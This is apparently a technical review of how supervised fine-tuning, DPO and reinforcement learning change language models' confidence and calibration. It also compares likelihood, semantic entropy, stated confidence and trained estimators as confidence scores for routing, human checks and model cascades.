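The objectives describe what happens to the training examples, but each update also changes the model's other predictions. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this side effect into three factors. If a model takes one training step on prompt *x<sub>u</sub>* with target *y<sub>u</sub>*, its predictions for another prompt *x<sub>o</sub>* change by approximately

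$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u).$$

*G* is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, *K* measures how similarly the network treats the two inputs, *A* converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities, and η is the step size. For example, when a network learns to recognise a handwritten 4, it also gives "4" a higher probability for similar-looking images of a 9.

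To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. During training they tracked the log probabilities of many responses to 500 of these prompts. SFT on the preferred responses had these effects:

| Response to the prompt | Log probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Preferred response (the target) | Rose throughout |
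| Rejected response, or a rewording of the preferred one | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Preferred response to a different training prompt | Rose throughout, more slowly than the target |
| Random words | Fell throughout |

The third row is the most surprising, because the model never saw those responses as answers to that prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with material from another. They measured the probabilities of exact long texts, which were all tiny, so the result doesn't show how often a model would make this mistake.

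They also found that the models treated all of ChatGPT's responses as similar, regardless of meaning, so training on one raised the probability of others. If this holds more widely, fine-tuning can raise the likelihood of a wrong answer because the answer matches the style of the training data.

### Where the probability goes in DPO

When Ren and Sutherland applied DPO, the preferred responses, the rejected ones and the rewordings of both all became less probable. They found that the lost probability had moved to the tokens that were already most probable. They call this the squeezing effect, and it comes from lowering the probability of an unlikely token through softmax.

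Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities below, and one large training step pushes down D. Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's probability, so A's rises most:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A's probability rises by 0.11, with about 0.04 coming from D and the rest from B and C. The step would have the same effect if A were wrong and B were right.

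Ren and Sutherland took the most probable token at each position of the preferred response and added up the log probabilities. Over eight passes through the training data, or epochs, of DPO, the total rose from −113 to −63. The log probability of the target responses had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens may not form a good or even coherent response, because the model chose each one to follow the preferred text, not its own earlier choices. The experiment shows that DPO can increase confidence in whatever the model already favoured, but not how often that is a mistake, because the researchers didn't mark answers as right or wrong.

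The same pattern appears in programming tasks. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), SFT steadily raised the probability of the preferred code, while DPO lowered it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to updates that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and provides a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

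Squeezing is worst when the rejected response was already improbable, as it often is when people or another model wrote it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, which weakened the effect. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's responses 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. These are judgments of quality, so they don't show that the model's confidence became more accurate.

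### Fine-tuning on free text

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) is the broadest test of what SFT does to confidence in free-form answers. The researchers fine-tuned six models on English-to-Afrikaans translation, SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and GSM8K (math word problems). They applied 12 confidence scores to each of the 18 model-task pairs, for 216 configurations. They describe the results as calibration, but they measured the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which reflects how well a score ranks answers by quality.

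| Change in PRR after SFT | Configurations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 112 | 43 |
| Better | 104 | 47 |

The researchers conclude that SFT substantially changes the reliability of confidence scores, in no predictable direction. The significant changes show that developers should retest a score after fine-tuning. The nearly even split in direction is weaker evidence of unpredictability, because it may come partly from how the scores were signed.

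For BART on SQuAD, for example, the PRR of the average log probability rose by 0.626, while the PRR of the average entropy fell by 0.638. High entropy means uncertainty, so its sign must be reversed before it can serve as a confidence score. The two scores moved in opposite directions in all 18 combinations, which suggests the researchers didn't reverse it. If so, the apparent decline for entropy was an improvement. In the results for BART, Flan-T5 and Llama 3.1, seven of the 12 scores almost always moved in the opposite direction to the average log probability, and four moved in the same direction.

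The average log probability ranked answers better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations and worse in five, four of which were on GSM8K. If seven other scores had always changed in the opposite direction and four in the same direction, there would have been 116 declines and 100 improvements in total, close to the reported 112 and 104.

The choice of starting point matters too, because before SFT some of the models continued the text instead of attempting the task, so their scores meant little. Between the first and last epochs of training, PRR fell in 110 configurations, but only two of these declines were significant. PRR sometimes fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, though.

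### More confident and worse

To see how individual answers changed, the researchers compared each answer after one epoch with the answer to the same question after full training. They used the average log probability as confidence and sorted the changes into four groups:

| | Quality rose | Quality fell |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rose | Concordant | Relatively overconfident |
| Confidence fell | Relatively underconfident | Concordant |

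For Llama 3.1 on SQuAD, confidence rose and quality fell for 51% of the answers, while confidence fell and quality rose for 12%. For Flan-T5 on translation, confidence fell and quality rose for 80% of the translations, and the reverse happened for only 2%. Relative overconfidence was the more common mismatch in 13 of the 18 combinations. Quality on SQuAD was measured by word overlap with a reference answer, so some of Llama's "worse" answers may just have used different words.

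The grouping has no category for answers whose quality stayed the same, which is a serious gap on GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong. A second analysis, of changes from one epoch to the next, has a related problem. For BART on GSM8K, confidence rose without an improvement in quality in 61.4% of cases, and with an improvement in 1.6%. The researchers infer that quality often fell as confidence rose, but the 61.4% includes answers that were wrong both times, as well as any that were right both times, so it can't establish that.

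Rising confidence on answers that stay wrong is still a problem for anyone using a fixed threshold. Its effect on ranking depends on whether confidence rises more on right answers. The researchers write that fine-tuning raises confidence on most outputs, but the epoch-by-epoch figures show a weaker trend than this suggests. In 13 of the 18 combinations, confidence rose on between 51% and 55% of outputs.

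The researchers suspect that confidence partly reflects how closely an output resembles the training data. They found small but significant links between the two on SQuAD and GSM8K. This fits the finding that SFT also raises the probability of responses that merely resemble its targets.

### Fine-tuning on a decision token

Fine-tuning looks much better when the output is a single label. Yaldiz and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 common-sense questions or 500 content-moderation examples. They tested each on the task it had learned and on a related dataset. The averages over all 12 combinations of model and dataset are:

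| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| RLVR | 86.0% | 0.133 |

With SFT, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by far more than accuracy rose, so the confidence values themselves must have improved. This improvement carried over to the related datasets. With RLVR, ECE fell by 0.049 and accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points, roughly what would happen if confidence stayed near 1 and the model got more answers right.

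The SFT models answered immediately, while the RLVR models wrote out reasoning first, so some of the difference in accuracy and calibration may come from the reasoning rather than the training objective. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its performance on the test set, so all the trained models may look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

The "base" models in this study had already been trained beyond pretraining. Yaldiz and colleagues imply in their discussion that the models had learned to follow instructions, and Xie and colleagues state that Qwen3's final training stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The models' high confidence before the experiment is therefore not evidence that pretraining causes overconfidence. More RLVR didn't fix an overconfident model, but the experiment can't show what RLVR does to a calibrated one. Yaldiz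 and colleagues expect RLVR to make a calibrated model overconfident too, but leave the test to future work.

### Confidence after written reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues then asked why RLVR had left confidence so high. They sampled 64 reasoned answers to each question from the models before RLVR. In 95% to almost 100% of these, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. They argue that reinforcement learning had no calibrated outputs to reinforce. Such outputs wouldn't have received a higher reward anyway, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

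The decision token may merely restate a conclusion the model has already written. To test this, researchers took a question that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same dataset that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and its confidence usually stayed close to 1.

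The result is easier to understand if we write *r* for the reasoning and add up all the ways to reach an answer:

$$P(\text{B} \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{B} \mid x, r).$$

Suppose a model's reasoning supports B in 60% of its attempts at a question and C in the other 40%, and each time the model gives the supported letter a probability of 0.99. The total probability of B is about 0.6, but the probability of the chosen letter in any single attempt is 0.99, whether that letter is B or C. The model's uncertainty appears in the variation between attempts, so sampling several of them can reveal it.

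The swapped reasoning was about a different question, so following it was a serious error, yet the decision token's probability gave little sign of the conflict. These probabilities may still contain some information, because small differences between values close to 1 might have separated right answers from wrong ones. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure that separation.

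The pattern doesn't hold for all reasoning models either. Müller and colleagues found that the probabilities DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 assigned to the answer letters stayed spread out on science questions, even after long reasoning. Their result for Qwen3 conflicts with that of Yaldiz and colleagues, possibly because Müller and colleagues' questions led the model to write at length about several options, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues limited outputs to 256 tokens in training.

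### SFT after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues compared the objectives more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO or DPO, using the same 35,000 examples and 1,600 training steps each time. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the SFT run also tested whether SFT can repair its effects. They measured confidence with their divided score, using the label for classification and the model's "Yes" or "No" about its own answer for mathematics and trivia. These are the averages over seven tasks:

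| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both calibration and ranking. ECE fell under the other two methods, and AUROC fell only under DPO, although Xie and colleagues summarise both methods as degrading confidence. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't fully explain it, because on TriviaQA without supporting documents, DPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy fell slightly.

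The detailed TriviaQA results show what changed. Each cell gives the accuracy of one of the ten groups in the ECE calculation, numbered from least to most confident, followed by its average confidence:

| Group | No further training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 34%, 0.98 | 23%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.00 |
| 5th | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.01 |
| 6th | 59%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.96 |
| 7th | 74%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 | 79%, 1.00 |

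Without further training, confidence was close to 1 even in a group with 34% accuracy. After GRPO, it jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 at around 50% accuracy. That jump is closer to the right place, which lowers ECE, but confidence was now much too low for some answers and much too high for others. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't simply raise confidence everywhere. Only SFT produced confidence values between these extremes.

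Extreme confidence values can still help rank answers by accuracy, but rounding them to three decimals can erase that ranking. On CommonsenseQA, before further training, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in each of the top eight groups, yet accuracy rose from 71% in the lowest of these groups to 98% in the highest.

The repair depended on the training text. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GSM8K's original solutions, its accuracy on that test fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions that the model had written itself, a method called self-distillation, accuracy rose to 94.6%. They trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair works on other kinds of question.

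GLM-4, a 9-billion-parameter model in the same study, complicates the explanation. Without any repair, its ECE was 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification tasks, compared with 0.100 to 0.357 for the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Xie and colleagues blame poor calibration on reinforcement learning, which they say is the last stage of training for nearly all modern models. Either GLM-4 is an exception that skipped this stage, or a model can go through it and keep well-calibrated labels. GLM-4's good calibration did not carry over to the three tasks where it judged its own answers, on which its ECE was 0.137 to 0.315.

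### Confidence on right and wrong labels

Few studies report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) does. Its models read a user's earlier reactions to comments on a Luxembourgish news site, then wrote 1 or 0 to predict whether the user would like or dislike the next comment. The researchers fine-tuned Ministral 3 on 57,185 reactions and tested it on other users.

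| Ministral 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| After SFT | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Confidence rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones, widening the gap between them from 0.03 to 0.12, which is real progress in telling the two apart. The fall in ECE is less impressive than it looks, because most of it came from accuracy rising towards average confidence, which barely changed (from about 0.74 to 0.75). The gap of 0.12 is also still modest, perhaps because people's reactions are hard to predict from a few earlier ones.

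### Why labels and free text give different results

SFT calibrated label scores well in three studies but had mixed effects on free-text scores. These results are compatible because the log loss acts on every token and the two kinds of score use those tokens differently.

With a label, the token that SFT trains is the same token that supplies the confidence score, so log loss acts directly on the score. In a sentence, most tokens concern wording. Suppose an answer has nine routine tokens and one name, and the name is right 70% of the time:

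| | Probability of each routine token | Probability of the name | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| After SFT | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The model's probability for the name is perfectly calibrated both before and after SFT, but the averaged score has gone from too low to far too high because the model has learned the expected wording. SFT could improve the ranking if the wording used to vary a lot, because it removes noise that hid the name's probability. It could also make the ranking worse by adding noise, if it teaches some phrasings better than others. This could explain why the average log probability ranked answers better after SFT in most combinations and worse in others.

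The training examples differ as well. Xie and colleagues included wrong answers labeled "No", so their model was trained directly on its mistakes. Ordinary SFT on free text uses only target answers and doesn't label any of them as bad. The studies also used different measures, with *Confident in a Confidence Score* measuring ranking and the studies of labels relying mainly on ECE.

If this explanation is right, SFT on free text should distort semantic confidence less than averaged likelihood, because semantic confidence adds up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings. The Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested after SFT alone stayed fairly well calibrated by that measure, but it is only one model. A proper test would train the same model on the same questions, once with labels and once with sentences, and compare both scores.

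### Putting confidence into the reward

Instead of adding SFT afterwards, developers can change the reward so that it depends on confidence. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, do this for mathematics. They find the number in a solution's working about which the model was least certain, and measure that uncertainty as an entropy *H*. They then add a term to the usual reward:

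$$r_{\text{confidence}} = \begin{cases} \alpha e^{-H} & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\beta e^{-H} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The term *e*<sup>−*H*</sup> is close to 1 when the model is certain, so the reward is largest for confident right answers and the penalty is largest for confident wrong ones. This sounds like a reward for calibration, but it isn't one. If a kind of answer is right with frequency *a*, the expected reward is

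$$e^{-H}\,[\alpha a - \beta(1 - a)].$$

When α equals β, the bracket is positive whenever *a* is above 0.5. Training then pushes an answer that is right 60% of the time towards full confidence, and one that is right 40% of the time towards the lowest possible confidence. The reward may help separate good answers from bad ones, but unlike a reward based on the squared error between confidence and outcome, it doesn't favour a confidence of 0.6 for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

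Wang and Zhang used a new form of SFT, followed by reinforcement learning with this reward, and raised average accuracy on two mathematics tests to 90.7%, compared with 88.6% for ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning. This result gives little evidence of how the reward affects confidence, because it measures accuracy and combines two changes.

Yaldiz and colleagues train the decision token with log loss and all the other tokens with GRPO. The target for the decision token gives the model's answer full probability if it is right and spreads the probability equally over all the options if it is wrong. They chose an even spread because pushing the wrong answer's probability any lower could make the model name a different option from the one its reasoning supports.

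This choice builds in some overconfidence. Suppose a model classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time. The target is 1 for the right answers and 0.5 for the rest, so the best confidence under this loss is 0.85. In the experiments, average ECE was still lower than with ordinary RLVR (0.085 compared with 0.133), and average accuracy did not fall.

A developer could also leave the training alone and fit a rising curve to the finished model's scores. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this with a method called isotonic regression. They fitted the curve on part of the OpenAI Moderation dataset and tested it on the rest, as well as on XSTest, a different set of safe and unsafe prompts. These are the average ECEs of the three models:

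| Method | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 0.113 | 0.153 |
| RLVR with the new loss | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| Ordinary RLVR, then a fitted curve | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| RLVR with the new loss, then a fitted curve | 0.033 | 0.049 |

The curve alone lowered ECE more than the new loss did, even on XSTest, except with the 4-billion-parameter model on that dataset. Combining the two gave the lowest averages. The curve needs no retraining, so it is the easier fix to try first if marked examples are available. But it can't improve the order of the scores, so a developer who needs better ranking would have to change the training or use a different score.

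## Likelihoods in use, and comparisons with other confidence measures

When an answer's confidence score falls below a threshold, a system takes a more expensive step, such as asking a person to check the answer or passing the question to a larger model. The cost of these steps determines how accurate the score has to be.

### What a miscalibrated score costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and a human check, which catches every error, costs 10. An answer that is right with probability *p* costs 100(1 − *p*) on average if it goes out unchecked. That is less than 10 only if *p* is above 0.90. In general,

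$$\text{threshold} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

An answer marked 0.95 therefore goes out unchecked, at an expected cost of 5. But if only 80% of answers marked 0.95 are right, each one costs 20 on average, while checking it would cost 10.

Underconfidence also wastes money. If answers marked 0.85 are right 98% of the time, sending them out unchecked would cost an average of 2 each, but the system has them checked at 10 each.

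A calibration error adds no cost if it doesn't change the decision about whether to check an answer. If a wrong answer cost only 20, the threshold would be 0.50, and an answer should go out unchecked whether its chance of being right is 0.95 or 0.80. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't depend on the threshold, so two confidence scores with the same ECE can lead to very different total costs.

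A developer with labelled answers can also try many thresholds and keep the one that works best. The scores must rank answers well, but they don't need to be calibrated. They must also take enough different values, and stated confidence can fail to do so. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from film reviews and give its confidence as a percentage. It used only eight different percentages, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Withholding the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which withheld 39.7%. Token probabilities vary continuously, so they provide far more thresholds.

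### Passing hard inputs to a larger model

A cascade runs a small model on every input and calls a large model only when the small one's score falls below a threshold. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per answer and the large one uses 10, a cascade that passes on 30% of its inputs uses 4 units per answer on average. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) tested which scores are best at choosing the inputs to pass on. They paired FLAN-T5 Base with FLAN-T5 Large on 17 datasets and measured the cascade's average quality over all possible thresholds.

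Summed and averaged likelihood had opposite length biases. In French-to-English translation, the summed score mostly sent the small model's long translations to the large model, while the averaged score sent short ones. An ideal rule, which ranked inputs by how much the large model actually improved the translation, also favoured sending long translations, though less strongly than the summed score did. The small model's longest outputs often contained repeated text, which left the large model a good deal to improve.

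Gupta and colleagues then tried scores based on the spread of an output's token probabilities. They sorted the probabilities and took the value at a fixed position, such as the lowest, or the one 80% of the way up. The lowest value reveals a single doubtful token that an average would hide, and in translation it flagged repetitions and unknown characters. No position worked best everywhere, so they trained a small network to combine several of these values with the summed and averaged scores. The table shows how much each rule improved on passing inputs on at random:

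| Dataset | Summed | Averaged | Lowest token | 80% position | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| French to English | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| TyDiQA (questions in Indonesian) | +7.4% | +3.9% | +6.5% | 0.0% | +2.2% |

The learned rule beat the summed score on nine of the 17 datasets, tied on two and lost on six. Gupta and colleagues describe its losses as minimal, but on the Indonesian questions it kept less than a third of the summed score's advantage. Its main benefit was avoiding the large failures on TriviaQA and MNLI.

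The TriviaQA result also shows why low confidence is not enough reason to call a larger model. The cascade's accuracy on that dataset averaged only 7% to 10%, so the large model probably failed on most of the hardest questions too. Passing on a question that both models get wrong costs money without improving accuracy. A cascade benefits only from questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right. The learned rule may have done better partly because Gupta and colleagues trained it to find those questions.

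### Likelihood in an agent workflow

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) presents a proof of concept for insurance pricing. Four agents prepare the data, model the risk of claims, review the work and explain it. A program converts the length-normalised likelihood of each agent's output into a probability of success, using a curve fitted to earlier runs. A Bayesian network, which records how each step depends on the ones before it, combines these probabilities into a confidence estimate for the whole workflow.

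The researchers ran the workflow with three small open models, ten times each on the original data and then on 20 datasets with deliberate errors:

| Model | Errors detected by the agents | Confidence, original data | Confidence, faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 0.735 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 0.551 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 0.601 | 0.583 |

Custers and Aslansefat rightly decline to treat likelihood as a probability of success, but converting it did not make it a useful warning of problems. Average confidence hardly changed when the data were faulty, even though the pricing models' prediction errors rose with all three language models. The workflow's confidence was also highest with Llama 2, which missed the most errors.

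### Rescaling on labelled answers

Temperature scaling, the simplest way to correct a calibration error, divides the logits by a constant *T*, as Kadavath and colleagues did with their chatbot. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled answers. With two options, a *T* of 2.12 lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.80 and one of 0.99 to 0.90. In the example with human checks, only answers that originally scored above about 0.99 would then go out unchecked.

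The method needs labelled answers but almost no computation. It applies the same constant to every kind of question, so if a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry, no single *T* fixes both. Free-form answers have no short list of options to rescale, so developers usually fit a curve that maps the final score to accuracy, as Yaldiz and colleagues did with isotonic regression.

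### Sampling and grouping by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The procedure of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program trained for this.
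3. Estimate the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c* from the probabilities of its answers, or simply from its share of the ten.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they form groups of six, three and one by meaning, it is 0.90, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The entropy describes the question as a whole and is not a probability, so a system that needs a probability must convert it.

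Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions, with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. This last measure is calculated from several sampled answers, so the experiment shows the benefit of grouping answers by meaning but does not directly test the likelihood of a single answer.

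The method requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing up to 45 pairs of them, each in both directions. It can't detect a mistake the model makes every time, because the entropy is then 0. Grouping errors can also make a correct answer seem doubtful, as in one example where the program put answers with a full date and answers with only the year in different groups.

### Asking the model

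Kadavath and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was true. This method takes one more pass over the question and answer and requires access to token probabilities. The model can instead state its confidence as a number, which doesn't require token probabilities but takes a few more tokens and, as with the film reviews, gives scores with very few distinct values.

Merdjanovska and colleagues combine the two ideas. They ask for a percentage and then use the probabilities of all ten digits at each position:

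$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units} = d).$$

If a model gives the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, and is certain that the units digit is 5, the score is 87 + 5 = 92. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. On the film reviews, the formula raised the number of distinct scores from eight to 630, and a user could then reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

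### Training an estimator

With enough answers marked right or wrong, a developer can train a model to predict which answers are right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) collected and marked about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, then trained estimators to predict the mark from the question and the answer. One kind of estimator was a small network that read the language model's last layer. The others also adjusted the language model through LoRA adapters.

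Training took one to three GPU-days per run. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. On exam questions without answer options, only the estimators that adjusted the model did well.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the estimators learn by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones but keeping the original marks, so that only the questions could help predict the marks. This estimator did about as well as the small network, but clearly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. Estimators therefore partly learn which questions are hard, which is all that the simulated score of Xia and colleagues measured.

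One model can estimate confidence in another model's answers. Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama itself did, so an open model could estimate confidence for a closed one.

The two groups got different results on how well trained estimators carry over to new questions. Farquhar and colleagues' estimator got worse when the training questions came from a different dataset, while Kapoor and colleagues' best estimator worked well on new subjects and on a different question format. The methods may explain the difference, because Farquhar and colleagues trained only a simple regression on the model's fixed internal values. Another of Kapoor and colleagues' estimators, a small network, also used fixed values, and it transferred poorly from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

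In a user study with 181 participants, Kapoor and colleagues showed people a model's answers to exam questions along with confidence scores. People relied more on answers that a trained estimator rated as high-confidence, and they mostly ignored random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most but did little to improve average accuracy.

### Results for single labels

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the untrained methods on four classification datasets. These are the averages for Qwen3-32B, where a cost of 1 means predicting the label alone:

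| Score | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.652 | 1.0 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, using digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence for the two best guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
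| Average of four stated confidences | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

AUARC is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system withholds more of the least confident ones. Answer-token probability had a slightly higher AUARC than stated confidence and used fewer resources, although its AUROC was lower. The ECE column is a poor guide to usefulness, since random numbers had a lower (better) ECE than all but one of the real confidence scores.

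Published AUARC values also depend on how researchers draw the curve between thresholds. Many join the points with straight lines, which treats the score as if it had thresholds between those points. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system withholds every answer. If a model is right 65% of the time and every answer has the same score, a straight line from 65% to 100% gives an AUARC of 0.825, even though the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Drawing the curve in steps gives 0.65. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. Answer-token probability scored 0.723 either way.

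### Results for short answers

Plain likelihood did much better on short factual answers. Lin and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on TriviaQA, on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and on CoQA (conversations about a passage). These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.886 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
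| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.882 | 0.721 | 0.717 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.718 | 0.570 | 0.540 |
| Agreement with five further samples | 0.825 | 0.727 | 0.699 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.902 | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Likelihood weighted by attention | 0.901 | 0.761 | 0.728 |

On TriviaQA, length-normalised likelihood came within 0.02 of semantic entropy and clearly beat agreement among samples, without any extra generation. The gap to semantic entropy was wider on the other two datasets. Asking the model did worst throughout. These models are small, however, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this method seems to improve with size.

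The last row is Lin and colleagues' method. They ask the model to judge its answer, ignore the judgment, and record which tokens of the answer the model's attention focuses on. They then give those tokens more weight in the likelihood. The method takes little computation, but it needs access to the model's internals and about 1,000 marked answers to find the ten most useful parts of the attention mechanism.

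Kapoor and colleagues found much less favourable results for likelihood on exam questions without answer options. It generally did not predict whether a model was right, and it was no more predictive in stronger models. Much of the difference may arise because a trivia answer is usually a name with few alternative wordings, whereas an exam answer may be a phrase or sentence that a model could word in many ways.

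### Whether reasoning scores need token probabilities

In long reasoning, most tokens have little to do with whether the final answer is right. The UQAC method therefore works backwards from the answer, uses attention to select the tokens the answer depends on, and multiplies their probabilities. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those probabilities explain UQAC's better calibration.

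They kept the selected tokens but replaced every probability with the same constant, so the score depended only on how many tokens UQAC had selected. With a constant of 0.95, for example, five tokens give a score of 0.77 and 20 tokens give 0.36. In the Qwen2.5 models they tested, this generally lowered the ECE further. The improvement in calibration therefore didn't require the original probabilities. However, a lower ECE doesn't show that those probabilities are useless for ranking.

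Li, Liu and colleagues went on to build a score from counting alone. A second, smaller model reads the finished solution, and a program counts the tokens at which the two models' predictions differ strongly. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 with each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. A second version raises the solution's average token probability to a power that grows with the count. These are the averages for eight models on four mathematics tests:

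| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.393 | about 0.73 |
| UQAC with average probabilities | 0.236 | 0.667 |
| Count of disagreements | 0.130 | 0.753 |
| Count combined with average probability | 0.132 | 0.808 |

Adding token probabilities to the count improved the ranking of solutions, raising the AUROC from 0.753 to 0.808. Likelihood alone also ranked them fairly well.

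The ECE values need more caution. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.1% of the problems in one test and 12.6% in another, yet the ECE of its likelihood was almost the same, at 0.436 and 0.428. If its confidence was about 0.93 on both, the ECE should have been about 0.17 and 0.80. The researchers computed ECE on repeated subsamples. If each subsample contained about as many right answers as wrong ones, the ECE would be about 0.93 minus 0.50, or 0.43, which matches the reported values. A developer would then see different calibration errors at the model's real accuracy. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers, so the ranking results are easier to apply elsewhere.

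In DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, stated confidence ranked answers best. Its average AUROC on four sets of competition problems was 0.837, compared with 0.672 for a count based on two small Qwen models. But asking for a confidence along with the solution lowered the model's accuracy from 57.5% to 51.5%, which a comparison of scores alone would not show.

### Which services return token probabilities

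Lack of access to token probabilities has become the main practical obstacle to using likelihood with the leading closed models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the settings that request these probabilities, because GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't support them. For other models, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says only that support can differ, particularly among newer reasoning models.

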